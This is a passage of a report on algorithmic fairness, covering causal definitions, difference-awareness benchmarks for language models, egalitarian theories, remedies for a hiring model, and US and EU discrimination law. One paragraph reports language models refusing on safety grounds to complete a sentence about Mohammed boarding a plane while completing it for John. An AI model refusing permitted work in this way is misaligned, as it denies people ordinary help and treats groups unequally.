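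They extend the argument to race. If growing up in certain neighbourhoods and going to certain schools is part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then there is no version of our law school applicant who differs only in race.

A woman rejected by the history department might ask whether she would have got in as a man. If we hold the department fixed, she probably wouldn't have, since history admits both sexes at the same rate. If we let the choice of department vary, she would more likely have applied to maths and had a better chance of admission. We can get both answers from the diagram, but it doesn't show which one is the test of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that either is, because both describe a world unlike the one in which the university made its decision.

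The objection is convincing against anyone who expects the diagram to settle what counts as discrimination, but less convincing as a claim about what sex is. One could reply that society's treatment of women explains why rejecting them is especially wrong without being part of what makes them women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also don't explain how to tell which features are constitutive. If all of them were, it would be hard even to say that sexism had lowered anyone's wages. They propose diagrams of what makes up a category, but developers would still have to work out how to use them.

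### What an audit changes

Correspondence audits, which swap the names on matched applications, largely escape the objection. They change a signal that the employer perceives, and one application can't alter what maths or a surname means to everybody else. Sen and Wasow, whom Hanna and colleagues cite, describe race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can manipulate. Kohler-Hausmann replies that such audits don't isolate an effect of race, though she accepts that they can provide evidence for a moral judgment. That evidence is enough for most purposes, because an auditor can object to an employer calling back one name and not the other without saying what race is. Counterfactual fairness requires much more, since the modeller has to reconstruct a whole upbringing.

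A rough category can also reveal a real disparity. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of harmless people in one group and 10% in another of the same size, and a clerk has put a random tenth of each group in the wrong column. The recorded rates will be

$$0.9\times30+0.1\times10=28\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.9\times10+0.1\times30=12\%.$$

The clerk's mistakes shrink the gap from 20 points to 16 but don't create it. Mistakes that depend on the outcome are more dangerous, for example if officers are more likely to write "Black" for people they arrest. Hanna and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several measures of race where possible. They prefer to report results by group to describe what a system does, and object to treating an equal rate as the goal.

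### When the same answer is the wrong one

Swapping names assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups. But calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling an atheist a terrorist, although only one word has changed. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether language models recognise such cases, an ability they call *difference awareness*. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on the idea that models should treat groups the same.

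They wrote eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The answer should differ between groups in half of the questions and be the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive and cover religious populations, occupations, American law and asylum. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four benchmarks are normative and cover stereotyped assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

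The difference-awareness score is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. A second score, contextual awareness, penalises a model for seeing differences everywhere. If $A$ is the number of those correct picks and $W$ the number of times the model picks a group when it should have treated both alike, the scores are

$$\frac{A}{1000}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A}{A+W}.$$

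A model with $A=600$ and $W=200$ scores 0.60 and 0.75. A model that always picks the right group, but also picks a group every time it shouldn't, scores 1 and 0.5.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on matters of fact. Given such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

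Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognize differences between groups but fall back on the question of equal treatment because it is easier to answer. They had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the normative questions. Overall accuracy includes the questions that call for equal treatment.

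| | Difference awareness, asked directly | In two steps | Overall accuracy, asked directly | In two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 17.2% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

The extra step always raised difference awareness, but it lowered overall accuracy on two of the four sets. On affirmative action, the model judged that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when the correct figure was 50%. The explanation is also doubtful for offensive phrases, where difference awareness was 43.9% when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the preliminary question and 42.7% when they supplied the wrong one.

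A low score on the normative sets may also reflect disagreement with their values, which makes it easier to dismiss than the descriptive results. In the affirmative-action set, "Black Americans" is scored as the right answer to a question about which group's representation among management analysts needs a greater effort. Someone who wants one rule for everybody would answer "neither" and score zero. Wang and colleagues accept that people will dispute these values and advise against averaging the eight benchmarks.

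### With the column or without it

Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma for designers. A system that uses racial categories helps to reinforce them and the hierarchy they came from, but a system that ignores them will still reproduce the inequality, and nobody will be able to measure it. Pymetrics's failures are already hard to count because most applicants in its records gave no race.

They propose software that would use facts about appearance, class and ancestry to find groups that society has segregated, then apply fairness corrections to those groups without naming a race. Hanna and colleagues reject this because people would read the new groups as races anyway, and groups that fit housing segregation may not fit what happens in courts or hiring. For example, a fairness test based on housing segregation could miss a court's harsher treatment of Black defendants from mixed neighbourhoods.

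In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) would keep race as a variable but add measures of people's surroundings, such as school funding per pupil. They model a college whose minority applicants live disproportionately in a poor region, and assume that applicants' preparation depends on their region and that race has no further effect. On that assumption, a college that reserved places by race and filled them with the best-prepared minority applicants would mostly take those from the rich region, and poor applicants of every race would gain little.

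A government can also change school funding, unlike a postcode or a person's race. But surroundings can't fully replace race as a variable. Benthall and Haynes cite research on American children who grew up on the same city block, attended the same schools and had parents with similar incomes, education and wealth. The Black boys still had lower upward mobility than the white boys, a gap that no measure of the neighbourhood or school would have shown.

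## Is the aim equal outcomes, equal standing or shared power?

Suppose an auditor has reliable data on race and sex, and a company's hiring model passes every fairness test she runs. Whether anything is still wrong depends on why equality matters. Most fairness metrics measure distribution, such as who gets the interviews or who bears the mistakes. *Relational egalitarians* care about whether people deal with one another as equals or rank one another as superior and inferior. Other critics mainly ask who controls the system. A company that interviews men and women at equal rates could still fall short by either of these other standards.

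### An employer who makes no mistakes

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, set out the formal argument behind Kasy's complaint that the usual metrics serve the decision-maker. They separate two quantities. An applicant's *merit*, $M$, is what the employer cares about, such as how much the person will produce. The *outcome*, $Y$, is what the applicant cares about, such as income. (In the earlier formulas, $Y$ stood for reoffending.) If $W=1$ means that the employer hires someone and $c$ is the wage, the employer wants to maximise

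$$\mu=E[W(M-c)],$$

and does so by hiring everyone whose expected merit, given their file, is above $c$. Kasy and Abebe mostly use equal precision as their measure of fairness, which requires

$$\pi=E[M\mid W=1,\,G=a]-E[M\mid W=1,\,G=b]=0.$$

The people hired from the two groups must be equally productive on average.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, E and F. A worker produces either one unit or nothing, and the wage is half a unit. In Group E, 80 applicants would be productive, and in Group F, 60 would. At first the employer can see only each applicant's group. Expected output per worker is above the wage in both groups, so he hires everyone. Then he buys a test that predicts productivity perfectly.

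| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from Group E | 100 | 80 |
| Hired from Group F | 100 | 60 |
| Productive share of those hired, Group E | 80% | 100% |
| Productive share of those hired, Group F | 60% | 100% |
| Total output | 140 | 140 |
| Total wages | 100 | 70 |
| Profit | 40 | 70 |

By the measure $\pi$, the employer has gone from unfair to fair. But 60 people have lost their jobs, 40 of them from Group F, and his profit has grown by exactly the wages they no longer earn. Kasy and Abebe prove more generally that if an employer predicts merit perfectly and maximises profit, the hiring rule is fair by definition. It would also be fair by the standard of equal error rates, since there are no errors.

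The example depends partly on the choice of metric. Hiring everybody satisfied equalized odds and demographic parity, so it was unfair only by the standard of equal precision. The new rule violates demographic parity, because it hires 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Someone who prefers accurate prediction could also argue that the firm now produces as much with fewer workers, and that taxes would share the gain better than jobs in which people produce nothing.

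In his later paper, Kasy works out what happens when prediction is slightly imperfect. If the employer made four mistakes and earned 68 instead of 70, productive applicants' chances of being hired could differ between the groups by at most 12 percentage points. But no real hiring test makes only four mistakes in 200. Where predictions are poor, as in the COMPAS case, comparing error rates can still reveal large differences between groups that the pursuit of profit hasn't removed.

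Kasy and Abebe's other examples concern inequality that the metrics leave out. In one, a government stops paying employers to hire from a group that starts out poorer. Hiring now follows merit alone and passes the test, but the variance of people's outcomes rises from 0.19 to 0.5, because the subsidy had been offsetting a disadvantage that arose outside the firm. In another, a rule requiring equal precision makes an employer turn away profitable workers from the group whose hires are less productive on average, which increases inequality within that group. This last example supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument against fairness constraints.

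They also tested the idea on ProPublica's data by comparing the real COMPAS scores with two hypothetical sets. One lowered Black defendants' scores by one point and raised white defendants' scores by one. The other was a perfect set that gave high scores only to people who did reoffend.

| | Adjusted by race | Real scores | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, among Black defendants scored above 4 | 67% | 64% | 100% |
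| Reoffended, among white defendants scored above 4 | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |

Precision becomes more equal from left to right. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races also increases at each step, but the gap in jail time rises from 12.2 days to 23.5 and then dips to 23.0, so the whole increase comes from the first step. Inequality among all defendants does grow with perfect scores. The estimates rest on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features got higher or lower scores as if at random. It is also unclear why perfect scores would add 13 days to the average defendant's jail time when about the same share of people would score above 4.

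### Why balancing stereotypes isn't enough

Esteem is harder to count and compare than days in jail. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) argues that distributive equality can't explain why representational harm is wrong. Kong builds on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote in 1999 that the point of equality is a society in which people relate as equals. Anderson later described three kinds of social hierarchy. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes mark a group as deserving contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give some people's interests little weight. In a hierarchy of domination, some people are subject to others who don't have to answer to them.

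Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. It is hard to say what the models distributed unequally. One possible answer is respect, or the burden of being portrayed badly, in which case a fair model would share that out equally.

Kong has three replies. First, esteem is a relation between people, so it can't be divided into portions. Second, as the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued, self-respect concerns what people can do and how others treat them, not something they possess. Third, the reason for wanting equal respect is that people are moral equals, which is already the relational principle. But someone who wants jobs shared equally could give the same reason, so the third reply would make that aim relational too, and Kong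 insists that distribution matters in its own right.

The first reply is more convincing, as attempts to fix models show. If an image generator often shows poor South Asian women when asked for shoplifters, a developer could replace half of them with rich white men. That would balance the numbers but not improve the portrayal of South Asian women. Removing bad portrayals can fail too. Kong cites researchers who found that language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but readily completed it for John, saying he went to Hawaii. Swapping names would still reveal this difference, so comparing outputs works as a test even if equal numbers aren't the goal.

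The relational aim can also conflict with accuracy. Kong accepts that most chief executives are men, but thinks a model that always draws them as men still does harm, because it strengthens the expectation that powerful jobs belong to men. Someone who only wants models to be accurate would not object to one that drew men in the true proportion.

### Mandy's loan

Injustice can also arise without anyone treating others with contempt. Young called an injustice *structural* when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Such injustice mostly results from people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.

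Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies this to Mandy, an invented single mother on low pay. A technology company expands in her city, and its well-paid employees buy up property. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She can't afford anywhere else, so she applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's software to decide who gets one. The software satisfies a metric of equal opportunity, and she gets the maximum amount. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But Mandy's rent and wages haven't changed, and she will probably sink into debt.

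The example shows that a fair loan can be the wrong remedy, though the bad ending was written into the story. Formal models such as Liu's can help to show whether a loan would leave someone like Mandy worse off, but building cheaper housing would not have been among their options unless somebody had thought to include it. There is also more blame to assign in this case than Young's definition suggests, because one very powerful company did much of the damage.

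Young held that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. How much a person should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act with others. The company could help pay for housing, its engineers could object to calling the loans a solution, and Mandy could join a tenants' group. Kasirzadeh treats structural and distributive justice as complements, and wants to keep metrics.

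### Whose interests count

Kasy and Abebe's second alternative to fairness metrics is to ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximises. They propose measuring power by working backwards from decisions to the value that they imply for each person's welfare. Suppose a place on a city's training course costs $c$ and would raise a person's income from $Y^0$ to $Y^1$. If the city gives places to people with features $x$, it acts as though an extra euro for them has a value $\omega$ of more than

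$$\omega(x)>\frac{c}{E[Y^1-Y^0\mid X=x]}.$$

If the city turns someone away, it must value an extra euro for that person at less than this. Suppose a place costs €1,000, and the city admits Ann, who would gain €500, but rejects Ben, who would gain €2,000. It then values an extra euro for Ann at more than €2 and an extra euro for Ben at less than 50 cents.

This is a good way to expose favouritism, but a city that misjudged who would benefit would get the same figures. The figures also show whose interests a rule serves but not who chose it, since a kind dictator and a popular vote could produce identical weights. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) studies the convenient case in which the decision-maker's own goal is to reduce inequality.

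Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, looks at control more directly. Balch uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's division of power into state, economic and social to argue that economic power dominates how algorithms are made, and that adjusting models leaves that power in place. Even the free software that outsiders use to build models, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, comes largely from big companies. Balch wants control to pass to the people who use algorithms. The analysis fits language models better than welfare systems, because many welfare systems belong to governments, and a city can dominate people who apply for benefits without making money from them.

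### Five remedies for one hiring system

We can compare the proposed remedies using the hiring company from the start of this report, where managers gave top ratings to 40% of men and 25% of women.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, would first ask whether that gap reflects a social hierarchy and whether the company's decisions make the hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he thinks the ordinary metrics are appropriate. Otherwise he would change what happens before and after the decision. The company would find out why women get fewer top ratings, and perhaps change how it assigns posts or what its managers reward. It would also make rejection less harmful, for example by training the people it turns away. Its last step would be to ask whether software could help, and it might end up using the software to choose people for training.

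Green developed this "substantive" approach for bail. He points out that a perfect risk score would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because discrimination has left Black communities with conditions that produce more crime. He would improve housing and education, jail fewer people whatever their risk, and offer support to those at high risk. Some places have stopped jailing people before trial for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and he reports that they saw no increase in reoffending. But "escaping" the impossibility theorems overstates what this approach does, because a court that jails anyone still has to choose between definitions of fairness, though less depends on its choice.

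Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang would change the scores directly. In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), they propose "doing away with fairness" and directing resources to people from whom institutions have withheld them. Their redesign of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, possibly lower scores associated with stereotypes of white masculinity, and adjust for combinations such as race and age. Our company might add 0.1 to every woman's score, so that a woman who scored 0.52 would get an interview and a man who scored 0.58 would not. If such a system proved impossible, they say, the company shouldn't use machine learning to hire. They expect public resistance and legal obstacles.

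A bonus for every woman might go mostly to women who grew up in rich areas. Tang and colleagues would therefore have the company compare applicants by conditions in the places they come from, such as school funding or transport. The company might find that people from poor areas lose points for lacking unpaid internships, and stop counting internships. Their data show large gaps that a comparison by race and sex can miss. The median income of Black women in California was \$38,000 in the least deprived areas and \$18,800 in the most deprived. In one Illinois-based health system with a single screening guideline, white women from poor areas had their first breast-cancer screening over three years later, on average, than white women from rich areas.

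Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that racial quotas in college admissions are less likely to hurt poor applicants from the majority when regions are more unequal, but that doesn't seem to follow. Minority applicants in their model have lower scores on average, so a college that admits a larger share of them than of other applicants must set a lower cut-off for all of them, including those from the rich region. Poor majority applicants face the higher cut-off however unequal the regions are.

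Another remedy is to let the people affected take part. The company could ask employees and past applicants to help choose the target variable, and they might choose whether a hire stays three years over whether a manager gives the hire a top rating. Kong's model is Masakhane, a project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages and made the decisions themselves. Kong thinks taking part has value in itself, because it lets people act as equals, but warns against "participation washing", where a company consults people for show. Amsterdam's Participation Council influenced the design of Smart Check but had little power, because it couldn't stop the pilot.

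The company could also decide not to build the model. It might choose whom to interview by lottery from the applicants who meet minimum qualifications, or go back to having managers read the applications. A lottery would remove the managers' judgment from the first stage, but it would give the best qualified applicant no better chance than the others in the draw. Having managers read the applications would return the decision to the people whose ratings may have caused the problem, as happened with Amsterdam's caseworkers.

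### Who decides, and who waits

Critics of these remedies can fairly ask how anyone would know that the company had failed. An error rate can turn out to be too high, but there is no agreed measure of whether managers and applicants relate as equals, so a company could ignore that standard and always claim to be meeting it.

Kong replies that four kinds of portrayal can serve as criteria: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, or treating its identity as fixed by nature. Any one of them is enough to show representational harm. But people will disagree about whether a story demeans someone, and Kong doesn't say whether one bad story in a million counts. Kasy and Abebe have a more exact answer. Their auditor picks an outcome, a measure of inequality and a population. She estimates the effect $h(x_i)$ that hiring each applicant has on the measure, multiplies it by the change $\Delta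 w(x_i)$ in that person's chance of being hired, and averages over the $n$ applicants:

$$\Delta\nu=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w(x_i)\,h(x_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the population that the algorithm covers. The formula makes effects on inequality about as testable as anything else that depends on causal estimates. It doesn't make equal standing testable, because equal standing isn't a distribution.

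People also disagree about the aims. People with very different politics can accept the rule "same score, same treatment" because it doesn't require a theory about which groups society has wronged. Reparation requires such a theory, and a figure for how much each group is owed. Kasy replies that the simpler rule isn't neutral either. He imagines an algorithm that passes over an employee for promotion because she is likely to have children, and an economist who judges it acceptable because it maximises profit. He is right that somebody's interests shape every rule, but some rules are still more widely accepted than others.

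An engineer who adds 0.1 to women's scores is making social policy that no voter approved, and a later engineer could subtract 0.1 instead. Most of the advocates share this worry. Green wants the public to decide whether to use an algorithm at all and which metric it should meet, and Davis and colleagues want the affected communities to help design it. The advocates can also reply that unelected people already choose what the software maximises. These are good answers for a city, which has voters, but they are weaker for a private employer, which has none and whose chosen community groups may not represent most of its applicants.

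The objection that matters most to applicants is that a woman who applies this year gains nothing from schools that improve in 2040. Kong says something can be done before society changes, and Kasirzadeh would keep metrics alongside wider reform. Reparation would change this year's scores. The difficulty is greatest for Green, whose first step turns most important decisions into occasions for reform. He says his approach expands formal fairness rather than replacing it, so the company could use an error-rate test in the meantime. But his three steps don't specify which test it should use for the ten thousand applications it has now.

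## What anti-discrimination law requires of automated decisions

The ten thousand people who apply to our hiring company this year have some legal protection, whichever theory of equality is right. In the United States, this protection comes mainly from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as the company would if it programmed its software to subtract 0.1 from every woman's score. *Disparate impact* means using a seemingly neutral practice that excludes one group more than another and that the employer can't justify, even if there was no discriminatory motive.

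### A case in three steps

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the software picks 1,500 of the men and 1,000 of the women for interviews. Nobody intended this difference. The software marks down anyone who has had a career break, because past employees with top ratings seldom had them, and more of the women than the men have taken one.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out three steps that a rejected woman would have to go through if she sued. She must first identify a particular practice that causes the gap, since showing that the workforce is unequal isn't enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of evidence against an Alaskan salmon cannery, where the cannery workers were mostly non-white and the other staff mostly white.

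The company must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It would probably argue that its scores predict top ratings. But if managers rate women harshly, a model that copies them will predict their ratings very well, so the strength of this defence depends on the quality of the target variable.

Even if the company succeeds, the woman can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative with a smaller effect on women. She might show that the same model predicts ratings equally well without the data on career breaks. Much of technical fairness research consists of finding such alternatives, so it is directly useful here. Obermeyer and colleagues found one for the hospital software by changing its prediction target from cost to illness.

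The four-fifths guideline belongs to the first of these steps. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Our company's impact ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67, so it fails. But a small firm that interviewed 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women would also fail, with a ratio of 0.6, and chance easily produces a gap like that. If our company had interviewed 1,500 men and 1,350 women, it would have passed with a ratio of 0.9, although chance would produce so large a gap less than one time in a thousand. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both problems by having agencies consider statistical significance and sample size. An employer that fails can still justify its practice, so a ratio below 0.8 doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

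### Two ideas of what the law is for

Legal scholars disagree about the purpose of these rules. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (2024), describe the two main positions. *Anti-classification* holds that decisions shouldn't depend on a person's race, sex or similar characteristics. *Anti-subordination* holds that the law should dismantle practices that keep a group in a lower position, even if this means taking race or sex into account.

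Disparate treatment fits anti-classification closely, but it is less clear which principle disparate impact reflects. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and both had little to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

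On an anti-subordination reading, *Griggs* stops an employer from turning unequal schooling into unequal jobs without a good reason. The Office of Legal Counsel instead reads disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" employers who hide deliberate discrimination. Both accounts can explain why a court would be suspicious of a pointless diploma requirement. But they lead to different results for software like our company's, which learned from the records without anybody wanting to exclude women. If disparate impact is only a test for hidden motives, the rejected woman has hardly any case.

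Keswani and Celis argue that most technical fairness methods follow anti-classification and share its weaknesses, such as ignoring how a group came to be disadvantaged. This is true of deleting the race column, but less obviously true of setting a separate threshold for each race. They can include methods of the second kind only because their definition of anti-classification also covers unjustified gaps in outcomes. A court concerned with whether an employer used race would treat the two methods differently, because only the second uses race to make decisions.

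### Corrections that may be unlawful

An employer that finds a racial gap in its selection results can break the law by trying to correct it. In 2003 New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the candidates' race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit.

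The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If hiring software counts as such a test, American employers could not legally use Hardt and colleagues' separate thresholds for each group or the bonus for women that Davis and colleagues' proposal suggests. The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action, but only in narrow conditions. According to the American Society of Employers, there must be a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated kind of job, and the measure must be temporary and not unnecessarily harm other employees.

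Changing a model before it scores anyone is legally safer. *Ricci* itself allows an employer designing a test to consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. So our company could probably drop career breaks from its model, or choose a better target, and apply the revised model to everyone. Reweighting the training data by group is more doubtful. It uses race or sex to build the model but not to judge any applicant, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it.

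The Office of Legal Counsel would go much further than *Ricci*. It argues that even race-neutral actions amount to intentional discrimination if their purpose is "altering racial balance". That view would put reweighting at legal risk, and perhaps any search for a model with a smaller racial gap. But employers have a reason to make that search, because at the third step of a disparate-impact case they can lose for refusing an alternative that affects one group less.

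### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, titled *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It came three months before his order on ideological neutrality in AI and doesn't mention AI. The order makes it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts, as far as possible. Agencies must give disparate-impact cases low priority, review pending ones, and reconsider old settlements. The attorney general must also look for ways to challenge state laws that impose this kind of liability.

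The order describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ "in certain circumstances". This overstates the doctrine, because a plaintiff has to show that a practice caused the gap, and the employer can then defend the practice. The order's argument about incentives is better founded, since New Haven threw out an exam because of the race of the people who passed.

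In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close every disparate-impact investigation, according to the employment lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One investigation concerned a claim by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC and lost because the judge held that she had no standing to challenge how the agency used its resources. The judge noted that she could sue Amazon herself.

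In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed the "effects test" from its lending rules, effective 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the lending statute.

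None of these changes repeals Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel tries to reinterpret the statute. Under its reading, an employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless shown to be arbitrary. Plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, but the office itself inserted the words "equally effective" into its quotation from the statute. Almost any model that predicts something an employer wants would pass this test, though it is hard to see why Congress would have written "business necessity" if convenience were enough.

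The opinion does not bind courts. Employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths guideline, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026. Rescinding them would remove a familiar benchmark but leave the statute's three steps in place.

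Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine on grounds that many supporters of accurate prediction could share. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law applies the same test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If the government stops enforcing that test, rejected applicants have to go to court at their own expense.

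### Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most closely watched attempt to apply anti-discrimination law to hiring software. Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring, including a feature that estimates how well an applicant's skills match a job. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, among other grounds. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a federal court in California let the age claims proceed as a preliminary collective action in May 2025, even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies. Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

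On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment law, because the plaintiffs had alleged that the company designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, and held that a company acting for employers is responsible for its own conduct. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software may infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and the theory that Workday is liable as an employer for its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

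An order from the month before may have a wider effect. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. She held that the results were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she held that this didn't waive the privilege. She also found that Workday didn't control its customers' data on applicants, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that software makes discrimination easier to detect if investigators can see the records. The plaintiffs can't yet see them, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that plaintiffs can't obtain the results.

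### Colorado replaces a duty with a notice

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

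Under the new law, our company would have to tell applicants that it uses software to help choose among them. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the software played and how to find out what kinds of data it used. The applicant could correct factual errors, but not the score. She could also ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and "does not default to the system output". The company would have to provide this review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

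Colorado has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, but a company and its software supplier can both still be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, each according to its share of the fault. A supplier can't use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the customer, and complying with the new disclosure rules is no defence against a discrimination claim. Only the attorney general can enforce those rules, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

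Disclosure helps a woman whose file contains a mistake, but it does much less for one whose file is correct, because she can't learn from a notice about her own application that the software picked 30% of men and 20% of women. Suppliers must disclose "known limitations", but the law doesn't require them to test for a gap they don't know about. The threat of a lawsuit may either encourage or discourage such testing.

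### New York publishes the ratio

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent audit, no more than a year old, of any automated tool they use to choose whom to hire or promote. They must publish the audit's impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which Colorado's notices leave out. They must also tell applicants about the tool in advance.

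The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Auditors don't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, and they can pool several employers' data, which could hide the kind of failure that researchers found for 82 of pymetrics's positions. A good ratio is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair, though a bad one would at least give applicants a starting point for challenging the tool.

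Few employers publish any ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs or overrides everything else the employer considers. Each employer decides for itself whether that describes its own tool, and an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

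### Europe regulates the data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its obligations on developers before they sell a system. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing and welfare as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned, examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as predictive policing systems that direct patrols.

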